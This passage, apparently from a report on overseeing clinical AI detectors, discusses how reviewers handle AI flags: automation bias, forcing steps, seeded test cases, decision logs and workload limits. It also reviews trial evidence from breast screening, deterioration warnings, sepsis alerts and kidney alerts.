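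Recording an initial decision is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. They had help from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

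When the AI was wrong, participants identified the right ingredient 27% of the time with a forcing step and 8% with an immediate explanation, compared with 49% without any AI. The forcing steps therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Across all questions, accuracy was about the same with either approach (57% and 56%), so the forcing steps must have led to about as many fewer correct answers when the AI was right as they added when it was wrong.

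People who enjoy effortful thinking tended to benefit more. The people who liked and trusted the system most did worst when it was wrong, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way for a hospital to choose between designs.

Forcing steps have had less encouraging results in clinical decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The review *Who Does What?* notes that some forcing steps have made automation bias worse or added to alert fatigue.

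In the earlier threshold example, a 30-second wait on each of the 486 flags would take four hours. Typing a reason might take as long, and none of the three steps in the meal experiment required one. Writing a reason could make reviewers check that the evidence supports their decision, but someone who has to do it 50 times a day will probably start pasting "not clinically relevant". A hospital could instead ask for a reason only when the final decision differs from the reviewer's first reading. Reviewers would then have few reasons to write, and the rule would apply equally to accepting and rejecting flags.

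### Explanations and heat maps

Software can show why it raised a flag, for example by highlighting a sentence in a report or overlaying a scan with a heat map of the areas that most influenced the score. This is meant to help reviewers notice when the reasons are bad, but in the meal experiment they mostly did not. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that visual and written explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

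In five experiments with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. A highlighted sentence in a radiology report meets this condition, because a coordinator can see in seconds that it reads "no aneurysm". A heat map on a scan usually doesn't, because even when it covers the aorta, the radiologist still has to measure the artery. It can, however, expose a gross error, such as a score based on the wrong organ.

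The format of an explanation also affects reviewers' accuracy. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists were most accurate when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format more familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

### Training on the tool's failures

Showing reviewers the software's typical mistakes, such as a normal branch of an artery marked as an aneurysm, could teach them which flags to doubt. Demonstrations of new software usually feature its successes instead. In a study outside medicine, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

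General teaching about AI seems less effective than steps taken at the moment of decision, and it did not protect the physicians in the trial that Sánchez describes. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence from diagnosis that such steps improve accuracy more than prior teaching about bias does. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* combines the two in an exercise for 185 medical students, who heard a lecture on AI's limits and then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Their accuracy rose with the chatbot, but this comparison does not measure the lecture's effect. The exercise does let each student see which answers they changed.

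Training adds little time per flag because staff do it only once, or once per software version. An update may remove the mistakes they learned to recognise and introduce new ones.

### Session length

Reviewers' attention can fade during long stretches of similar cases. European Union aviation security rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least 10 minutes away from them. The same rule would keep reviewers of AI-flagged findings away from the queue for up to a third of their time, although they could phone patients during the breaks.

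The clinical evidence does not clearly support such a strict limit. In a trial of about 1.2 million women in the English breast-screening programme, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the two readers of each batch go through it in opposite orders, so that any loss of attention would affect different women. They found practically no difference in cancers detected. But the batches averaged only about 30 women, so the trial provides little evidence about reviewers who work through flags all afternoon.

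In the flight simulator experiment, people monitored the software well when they had no other task. Protecting reviewers from phone calls and messages during a session may therefore help more than shortening it.

### A second reader for selected cases

A second reviewer can catch both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected flags, but reviewing every flag twice doubles the work. Suppose the first reviewer in the threshold example wrongly rejects 10% of correct flags and rejects all the incorrect ones. Suppose also that a second reviewer, who is equally accurate and makes independent errors, checks every rejected flag.

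| Rejected flags that get a second reading | Second readings | Aneurysms recovered | Readings per aneurysm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (scores above 0.5) | 405 | 8 | 50 |
| Only those with scores above 0.8 | 57 | 6 | 9 |

The selective rule recovers most of the aneurysms with a seventh of the work. In practice both rules would recover fewer, because a case that is hard for one reviewer tends to be hard for the next. The second reader also has to judge without seeing the first reader's decision, but screening programmes differ in how much they share between readers, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*.

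The hospital should set rules for when a second reading happens rather than leave the choice to the reviewer. The veterinary radiologists wanted a colleague's opinion on only about 1% of findings, and those who had read first were less likely to want one when they disagreed with the AI. It is also sensible to have a second reader check inexperienced reviewers' decisions. Cırıl and colleagues point out that AI output tends to affect junior doctors most, helping them when it is correct and harming them when it is wrong.

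### Seeded cases

None of these measures shows how accurate a hospital's reviewers are. One way to find out is to add cases with known answers to the review queue. Airports do this because real bombs are far too rare to show how well a screener performs. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds or lets the bag pass, a message explains that the weapon was not real.

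A hospital can measure reviewers' errors by adding test cases with known answers to their work. Cases with wrong flags measure commission errors, where the reviewer accepts a wrong flag. Cases with unflagged findings measure omission errors, where the reviewer misses a finding the AI didn't flag. The hospital also needs to include some correct flags, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects every flag would get a perfect score for commission errors. Testing for omission errors works only if reviewers see unflagged cases, as radiologists do when they read every scan.

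Suppose that a reviewer rejects 45 of 50 seeded wrong flags, a rejection rate of 90%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion p observed in n cases:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a reviewer rejects 45 of 50 wrong flags planted as a test, the 95% confidence interval for their rejection rate runs from about 79% to 96%. A colleague who rejects 42 of 50 has an interval of 71% to 92%, so the hospital cannot tell which of them is better. Fifty cases are enough to identify a reviewer who accepts half of all wrong flags, but not to rank competent reviewers. Even with 180 rejections out of 200, the interval would run from 85% to 93%. The rate also means little if the planted flags are easier to recognise than real wrong flags.

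Seeding might improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it. In the first invented example, only two of the 970 unflagged reports described an aneurysm. Adding 18 seeded reports of aneurysms would bring the share back to 2%, which should counter the tendency to miss rare findings, though reviewers might then raise more false alarms. The closest clinical test is the breast-screening experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, who added known cancers to ordinary work to measure performance rather than improve it. No clinical trial appears to have tested whether regular seeding makes reviewers more accurate.

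### False cases in live care

Reviewing 50 seeded cases at 10 minutes each takes more than eight hours and can delay reviews for real patients. If a reviewer receives 5.5 flags an hour and can check six an hour, adding one seeded case for every 20 real flags would raise the mean time to a completed review from two hours to nearly four and a half. Seeding therefore suits queues with spare capacity and is hard to justify for suspected bleeds in the brain.

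Staff may act on a seeded test case as if it were real. A coordinator might phone a patient who does not exist, or a radiologist might interrupt a surgeon. The software should therefore reveal each seed as soon as the reviewer decides, before any order or message leaves the system. Seeds should be old, anonymised cases with a settled diagnosis. Hiding a correct flag on a current patient's scan to test whether the radiologist notices the finding would expose that patient to harm.

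Reviewers deserve to know in advance that the queue contains seeded test cases, though not which ones. They should also know how the results will be used. If a manager uses the results to discipline reviewers, they have a reason to spend their time trying to spot the test cases.

The trial protocol *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* describes a way to run blinded tests of clinicians in live care. A workstation randomly assigns each CT scan to real or sham AI. A junior radiologist reads the scan first, and the AI then shows only aneurysms the radiologist did not report, so the real and sham versions are hard to tell apart.

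### A record of each decision

Hospitals can also learn from real cases if they record the reviewer's initial decision, the AI output, the final decision, the time spent and, once known, the correct answer for each case. Most existing logs contain only the AI output and the final click, so hospitals cannot tell from them whether the software changed the reviewer's mind.

| Initial decision | AI output | Final decision | Truth | Type of event |
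|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aneurysm | Flag | Aneurysm | No aneurysm | Harmful change (commission error) |
| Aneurysm | No flag | No aneurysm | Aneurysm | Harmful change (omission error) |
| No aneurysm | Flag | Aneurysm | Aneurysm | Helpful change |
| No aneurysm | Flag | No aneurysm | Aneurysm | Inappropriate override |
| No aneurysm | No flag | No aneurysm | Aneurysm | Miss that only an audit or later illness reveals |

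In the trial by Everett and colleagues, some physicians answered before consulting the AI. After they consulted it, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. That is a good balance, but it depends on how often the AI was right. To measure how well reviewers resist wrong output, the hospital should divide the number of harmful changes by the number of cases in which the reviewer was right at first and the AI was wrong. It should divide the number of inappropriate overrides by the number of correct flags.

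The record can also be used to compare reviewers' final decisions with their initial decisions and with the AI alone. Gaube and colleagues define synergy as a person and an AI together doing better than either would separately, and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight. The veterinary radiologists did not achieve synergy, since the AI alone was more accurate than they were with its help.

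Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, used a similar record in an experiment. Fifty physicians answered questions about a video of a patient with chest pain, then reconsidered after advice from GPT-4. The patient was either a White man or a Black woman, so the researchers could check whether the advice affected decisions about the two patients differently. A hospital can also break down its own record by patient group.

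A quick review may reflect skill or neglect, so review times need careful interpretation. In *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from two ophthalmologists who marked signs of diabetic eye disease on 36 pairs of images. They adjusted for each doctor's speed and each image's difficulty, because otherwise a doctor who happened to get the easy images would have looked efficient. The AI's marks did not significantly change the time per image, but the doctors confirmed more lesions with them.

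The hardest part of measuring reviewers' errors is establishing whether each flag was correct. Confirmed flags usually lead to another scan, but nobody follows up rejected ones. A hospital that counts only known errors will therefore find many wrongly confirmed flags (commission errors) and few wrongly rejected ones (inappropriate overrides). It can correct this by having an expert reassess a random sample of rejected flags without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

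### Auditing unflagged cases

A simple random sample of unflagged cases is an inefficient way to look for missed findings. At a threshold of 0.5 in the earlier example, 9,514 of the 10,000 reports are unflagged, and 10 of these describe an aneurysm. An auditor who reads 500 unflagged reports at random has about a 58% chance of finding none of the 10. Finding none in the sample would still be compatible with more than 50 missed aneurysms.

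The auditor can find more missed aneurysms by concentrating on reports that the software came close to flagging. In that example, 1,097 reports score between 0.2 and 0.5, and they contain eight of the 10 missed aneurysms. By reading 500 of these reports, the auditor would find about four, with less than a 1% chance of finding none. The hospital then has to weight the results, because it sampled this group more heavily. It should also read some reports with very low scores, because an aneurysm that the software scores at 0.02 may belong to a type of case it cannot recognise.

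### What checking AI is like as a job

All these measures depend on reviewers being willing to keep checking. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for errors the AI was likely to make, to concentrate on borderline cases, or to pick the answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark.

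Picking enjoyable cases would protect patients poorly, though it is a natural response to an impossible task. Participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution, and contact with others doing the same job. Marking tests is far from clinical work, but a coordinator who spends all day alone rejecting wrong flags might well want the same things. Regular meetings about difficult flags would meet some of these needs and give reviewers feedback.

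### When there is too much to check

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, so that people approve things they have not really checked. Substantive review requires

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs, L the time needed to review one properly, and C the reviewers' available time. If 300 flags a week need 10 minutes each and reviewers have 40 hours, they can do only 80% of the work. Either 60 flags go unread or the average review shrinks to eight minutes. In patent offices, Naito notes, examiners who got less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and these were less likely to be valid.

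The hospital's own figures may make review look more successful even as reviewers miss more errors. If review volume doubles and the chance of catching an error falls from 90% to 80%, reviewers catch 78% more errors than before but miss four times as many.

Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, hiring enough reviewers to double capacity would keep up with the growth for only 2.6 years. Better AI may not reduce the total amount of checking, because it may produce more output and will still make some errors. If a second AI checks the first, somebody still has to check the second. Naito also objects to accepting nominal review as long as the AI makes fewer errors than people do, because the absolute number of serious failures matters and can rise if volume grows faster than the error rate falls.

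That last answer is less convincing in a hospital, where processing more scans with software does not bring in more patients. Naito excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff from the argument because the institution controls its caseload and added capacity may keep pace. But a hospital that installs another detector every year increases the flags per patient, and its reviewers can end up in the same position as the patent examiners. Unlike a patent office, the hospital can raise a threshold or switch a detector off.

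## What trials show about patient outcomes

A hospital deciding whether to keep a detector needs to know whether patients do better with it. Accuracy, reading times and override rates do not measure this, because a reviewer may confirm a correct flag too late to help, or when the patient's doctor was already about to start the same treatment. The best evidence comes from trials that compare patient outcomes with and without the software. The strongest results are in breast screening. Alerts about hospital patients have had mixed effects, including more deaths at two hospitals in one trial.

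### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Lund University explains that the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. About 90% of mammograms went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

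Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the workload and the cancers detected. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect but that were diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

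| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

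With the software, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same rate of false positives. The trial counted readings rather than hours, so it does not show how much working time the software saved.

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, just meets that target. The confidence interval also includes no change, and an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the reduction was not statistically significant. A breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) therefore overstates the result by calling it a clinically relevant 12% reduction.

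The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but prevented only about 11 interval cancers, if any. Random assignment should have made the two groups alike, so the other 65 or so are probably cancers that would have been found later or would never have caused harm. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that cannot help the woman.

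Those 65 cancers also account for more than half of the gain in sensitivity, the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Without them, sensitivity in the AI group would be about 77%.

The expert panel thinks the additional cancers suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial also found more aggressive cancers but no more low-grade in situ cancers, which have not grown into surrounding tissue. However, small tumours are also the most likely to include some that would never have caused harm. The next screening round should help to settle this, because fewer cancers should appear in the AI group if AI found them early.

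The radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that MASAI tested one AI system on one type of machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced readers. The trial did not measure long-term outcomes such as deaths.

### Breast screening in Germany

PRAIM, the German study in which some radiologists switched viewers after reading the mammograms tagged as normal, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two of the study's 119 radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose whether to use the AI. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of the two used it.

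The software tagged the 57% of mammograms with the lowest scores as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram among the 1.5% with the highest scores to be normal, the software showed the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to reconsider. The researchers call this second function a safety net.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference of −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%).

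These figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment, because radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 detected cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the group read without AI. The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The researchers chose the method after simulating the radiologists' behaviour, and a test with a sham intervention correctly found almost no effect. These checks make the result more credible, but MASAI is stronger evidence. Some of PRAIM's researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

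More than half of the additional cancers found in PRAIM were in situ. The rate of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so overdiagnosis is a bigger worry there than in MASAI.

The safety-net prompt appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They reconsidered about 11 mammograms for each cancer found this way, a light workload for a group of 260,739 women. According to the paper, these 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected prompts were correct.

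The PRAIM results also hint at omission errors. Among mammograms tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The "normal" tag may have made radiologists less careful, or they may have moved odd-looking mammograms to the other viewer. Even if all 16 missing cancers were omission errors, radiologists probably found many more than 16 because of the safety net.

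### How less reading can find more cancer

Radiologists can read less and still find more cancers because the software helps them focus on the mammograms most likely to show cancer. In PRAIM, the mammograms tagged as normal contained 45 of the 2,881 detected cancers, or about one cancer per 5,800 mammograms, compared with about one per 70 in the rest. Skipping a second reading of the mammograms tagged as normal would therefore miss very few cancers. Radiologists using AI spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal, 30 seconds on one without a tag and 99 seconds when the safety net was involved.

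Screening also has conditions that many hospital wards lack. Trained readers do one task, and a flag leads to a definite next step: recall for further imaging and, if needed, a biopsy, which usually confirms or rules out cancer. The programme counts recalls, biopsies and cancers, so it can detect a decline in performance. There is also time for a second look between a mammogram and its result.

Other programmes have had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI and reading workload fell by 33.5%, although the comparison was not randomised. But such improvements depend on the tool and where it is used in the screening process, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

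### Warnings that a patient is getting worse

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) is an AI warning system based on how nurses record hospital patients' care. A nurse who is worried about a patient tends to check on them more often and at unusual times. The software turns this pattern into an hourly risk score, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Clinicians on the ward, who also have other patients to look after, see a coloured indicator that does not interrupt them.

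The trial randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients in units with CONCERN died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports 60,893 hospital stays, about half of them with the system. The ratio of the death rates is 0.58, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.70 if patients' outcomes are treated as independent. The true interval is wider because patients in the same unit share staff and other conditions.

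Becker's Hospital Review reports a 35.6% lower risk of death, an 11.2% shorter stay and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. The reduction in risk of death is smaller than the raw difference of 42%, presumably because it was adjusted for differences between patients. The sepsis result deserves less weight because the aims in the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, covered deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests, intensive care transfers and readmissions, but not sepsis.

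This is encouraging evidence for passive warnings, but CONCERN differs from most detectors because its score reflects the worry of a nurse who has already seen the patient. Part of the benefit may therefore come from doctors taking that worry more seriously. Clinicians also knew whether their unit had the system, which may have changed how they worked. Liu, a clinician writing for JournalFeed, advises hospitals to increase intensive care capacity before adopting CONCERN.

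*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) describes an earlier programme in which dedicated remote nurses reviewed the records of patients flagged as high-risk and contacted the hospital's rapid-response team. Fewer patients died within 30 days of an alert than at hospitals that did not yet have the system (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 0.78 to 0.90). The researchers did not assign hospitals at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

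In another approach, an alert prompts a nurse and a doctor to meet whenever a patient's score crosses a threshold. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, describes a study by Gallo and colleagues that compared patients just above and just below that threshold. These patients are nearly alike, so the comparison comes close to a randomised one. The alert and meeting reduced the share who needed escalated care by 10.4 percentage points. This result applies only to patients near the threshold, and those with much higher scores may benefit more or less.

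*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, a randomised trial of alerts about high-risk electrocardiograms, reported a far larger effect. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% died of heart causes when their doctors received the alert, compared with 2.4% when they did not (hazard ratio 0.07, 0.01 to 0.56). Patients in the alert group received more intensive care, which could have helped, but a 93% reduction is hard to believe. The wide interval suggests that the result is based on few deaths.

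### Sepsis alerts

SCREEN, a randomised trial at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, tested a rule-based sepsis alert. The software checked breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, and alerted if at least two were abnormal within 12 hours. The alert went to the patient's nurse and doctor, who were expected to acknowledge it and document their response, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

All wards began with the alert running silently, then switched to visible alerts in random order. Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 admissions. The last column shows adjusted risk or odds ratios.

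| | Visible alerts | Silent alerts | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Needed drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| Emergency call, usually for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| Started kidney replacement therapy | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
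| New *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

Almost the same share of patients died in both groups, so the 15% reduction appears only after adjustment. This design requires adjustment because visible alerts became more common as the trial went on, while the COVID-19 pandemic was changing the mix of patients. The adjusted result implies that about 3.7% of the patients with visible alerts would have died if the alerts had not been visible.

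It is unclear whether those patients were at higher risk. More of them had COVID-19 on admission (11.8% against 5.2%) or a weakened immune system (22.7% against 15.8%), but fewer met the criteria for an alert (14.6% against 17.6%). The trial is therefore weaker evidence of fewer deaths than its narrow confidence interval suggests.

The increase in *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, could be a side effect of more antibiotic use. Among patients who triggered an alert, 80.8% started new antibiotics when the alert was visible, compared with 72.2% when it was silent. The increase in kidney treatment and emergency calls is harder to explain and may partly reflect the pandemic.

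Trials of AI sepsis alerts have mostly measured the treatment patients received. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a randomised trial by Scott and colleagues of an alert for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. In one group, 39.0% of patients received the intended early treatment, compared with 38.9% in the other. The alert made no material difference to shock or the time to antibiotics.

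*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two smaller randomised studies with more favourable results. In a Thai hospital, an AI alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median time fell by only four minutes. In the other study, an emergency department combined a warning in the health record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the software, since the message gave the task to someone who could get the drug to the patient sooner.

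### Earlier sepsis studies without random assignment

TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) is an AI sepsis alert that about 2,000 clinicians used at five Johns Hopkins sites, according to Scientific American. The main study monitored 590,736 patients and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the software had flagged before they received antibiotics. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they did not. The median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter, according to *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*.

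That study went further than the accuracy tests of Epic's sepsis model, but clinicians decided which alerts to act on. A patient with a fever and a clear infection is easy to confirm and treat. Someone with vague symptoms and several other illnesses may wait longer for confirmation and be more likely to die, whatever the clinician does. The researchers adjusted for severity, but health records don't capture these differences well. Because every patient in the analysis had triggered an alert, the study cannot show whether a hospital with TREWS has fewer deaths than one without it. Suchi Saria, who led the work, founded a company that develops the system.

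Researchers at the University of California San Diego compared sepsis patients in two emergency departments before and after the introduction of COMPOSER, an AI sepsis alert for nurses. In-hospital mortality afterwards was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (0.3 to 3.5). This figure includes patients whose alerts clinicians ignored, but anything else that improved sepsis care during those months could have contributed to the reduction.

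Comparing mortality before and after a hospital introduces an alert system can be misleading. *Digital innovation in healthcare* analysed records of 718,000 patients from 2010 to 2020 in four groups of British hospitals, three of which introduced a sepsis screening tool. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower afterwards in all four groups, including the one that introduced only an electronic record system. After the researchers allowed for existing trends, mortality fell significantly in two of the three groups with a screening tool. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* also found lower mortality across 18 studies (relative risk 0.81, 0.71 to 0.91), but the same caution applies to any of those studies that compared different periods.

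### Kidney alerts that did not help

Software can detect acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, by applying a fixed rule to blood tests. These alerts are usually correct, so trials of them test whether correct information is enough to help patients.

F. Perry Wilson and colleagues first ran two randomised trials of alerts that told doctors a patient had acute kidney injury but did not prompt a particular treatment. The alerts did not improve patients' outcomes in either trial. In the larger trial, published in 2021 and covering 6,030 patients at six hospitals, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those in the group without alerts. At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the other group.

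These two hospitals had only 765 of the patients, and comparing many subgroups sometimes produces a large difference by chance, but the result is too serious to ignore. Nobody has established the cause. Doctors may have responded to correct alerts with the wrong treatment, for example by giving fluids to patients whom extra fluid could harm.

The next trial therefore tested alerts that suggested an action. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) studied 5,060 patients with kidney injury at four hospitals. All were taking at least one of three kinds of drug that may affect the kidneys: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood pressure drugs, or proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid.

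| | Alert | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor stopped at least one of the drugs within 24 hours | 61.1% | 55.9% | 1.08 (1.04 to 1.14) |
| Injury worsened, dialysis or death within 14 days | 23.1% | 25.3% | 0.92 (0.83 to 1.01) |
| Death within 14 days | 10.0% | 11.2% | 0.90 (0.77 to 1.06) |

The alert changed prescribing, but its effect on patients could be due to chance. A simple formula shows why a large effect was unlikely:

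Change in outcomes = share of patients whose treatment changes × change in risk for those patients

The alert led doctors to stop a drug within a day in about five more patients per 100. If these patients had the average risk of 25.3%, preventing every bad outcome among them would lower the overall rate by 1.3 percentage points. The observed difference was 2.2 points, so chance or some other effect of the alert must explain part of it. Of the drugs studied, guidelines advise most clearly against painkillers, but doctors in the usual care group had already stopped 79% of painkiller prescriptions, which left little for an alert to improve.

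Patients taking proton pump inhibitors did somewhat better with the alert (relative risk 0.88, 0.79 to 0.98), but Wilson and colleagues estimated that stopping those drugs accounted for only about a tenth of the benefit. Other changes in care may have helped, or this may be another chance result in a subgroup. The alert's effect also differed between the four hospitals, which is a reason to test alerts locally even after a large trial.

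### Triage of brain bleeds and lung clots

Most of the evidence on software that moves suspected brain bleeds and lung clots up the reading list is about time. The University of Chicago study described earlier found that reports on lung clots arrived about 22 minutes sooner during working hours, but a faster report helps only if treatment also starts sooner. A doctor who strongly suspects a clot may have given a blood thinner before the scan. For a brain bleed, the benefit depends on whether a surgeon or an intensive care bed is available.

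No randomised trial appears to have established that these tools reduce deaths or disability from brain bleeds or lung clots. Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose that 5% of patients with a clot die and that faster reporting reduces this to 4.5% (invented figures). With the usual standards for statistical power and significance, the number of patients needed in each group is about

16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

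where p is the risk of death and d is the reduction. That comes to about 30,000 patients with a clot in each group. A trial could instead measure time to treatment, which needs fewer patients and comes closer to a health benefit than time to report. It should also include unflagged patients, who may wait longer.

### Which features go with benefit

The randomised trials differ in several ways that might explain their results.

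| Trial | Software | What clinicians did with the output | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | AI | Read each mammogram and decided on recall | More cancers found, no clear change in interval cancers |
| CONCERN | AI | Saw a score that did not interrupt them | Fewer deaths |
| SCREEN | Rules | Acknowledged the alert and assessed the patient | Fewer deaths after adjustment, some possible harms |
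| Scott and colleagues | AI | Saw an alert for septic shock | No material difference in shock |
| Kidney alert, 2021 | Rules | Received information about the injury | No overall benefit, more deaths at two hospitals |
| Kidney alert, 2023 | Rules | Received a prompt to stop a drug | No clear benefit |

The more useful alerts tend to come with a clear response and a person responsible for it, such as the radiologist who recalls a woman, the remote nurse who calls a rapid-response team or the pharmacist who speeds up an antibiotic. The 2023 kidney trial is a partial exception, since its alert specified an action and still had little effect. That result suggests that an alert also needs to prompt something clinicians are not already doing. Whether an alert uses AI or interrupts clinicians does not explain which alerts succeed. An AI alert made no difference in the trial by Scott and colleagues,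 while a rule-based one may have saved lives in SCREEN.

Comparisons between these trials are not randomised, even where the trials themselves are. CONCERN and the kidney trials differed in their patients, hospitals, outcomes and staffing as well as in how the warning appeared, so CONCERN's success does not show that a coloured indicator works better than a pop-up. To find out, researchers would need to give hospitals the same software and randomise how each responds to its warnings, for example with a message to the ward doctor in some and a dedicated nurse reviewer in others.

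### What the trials leave unmeasured

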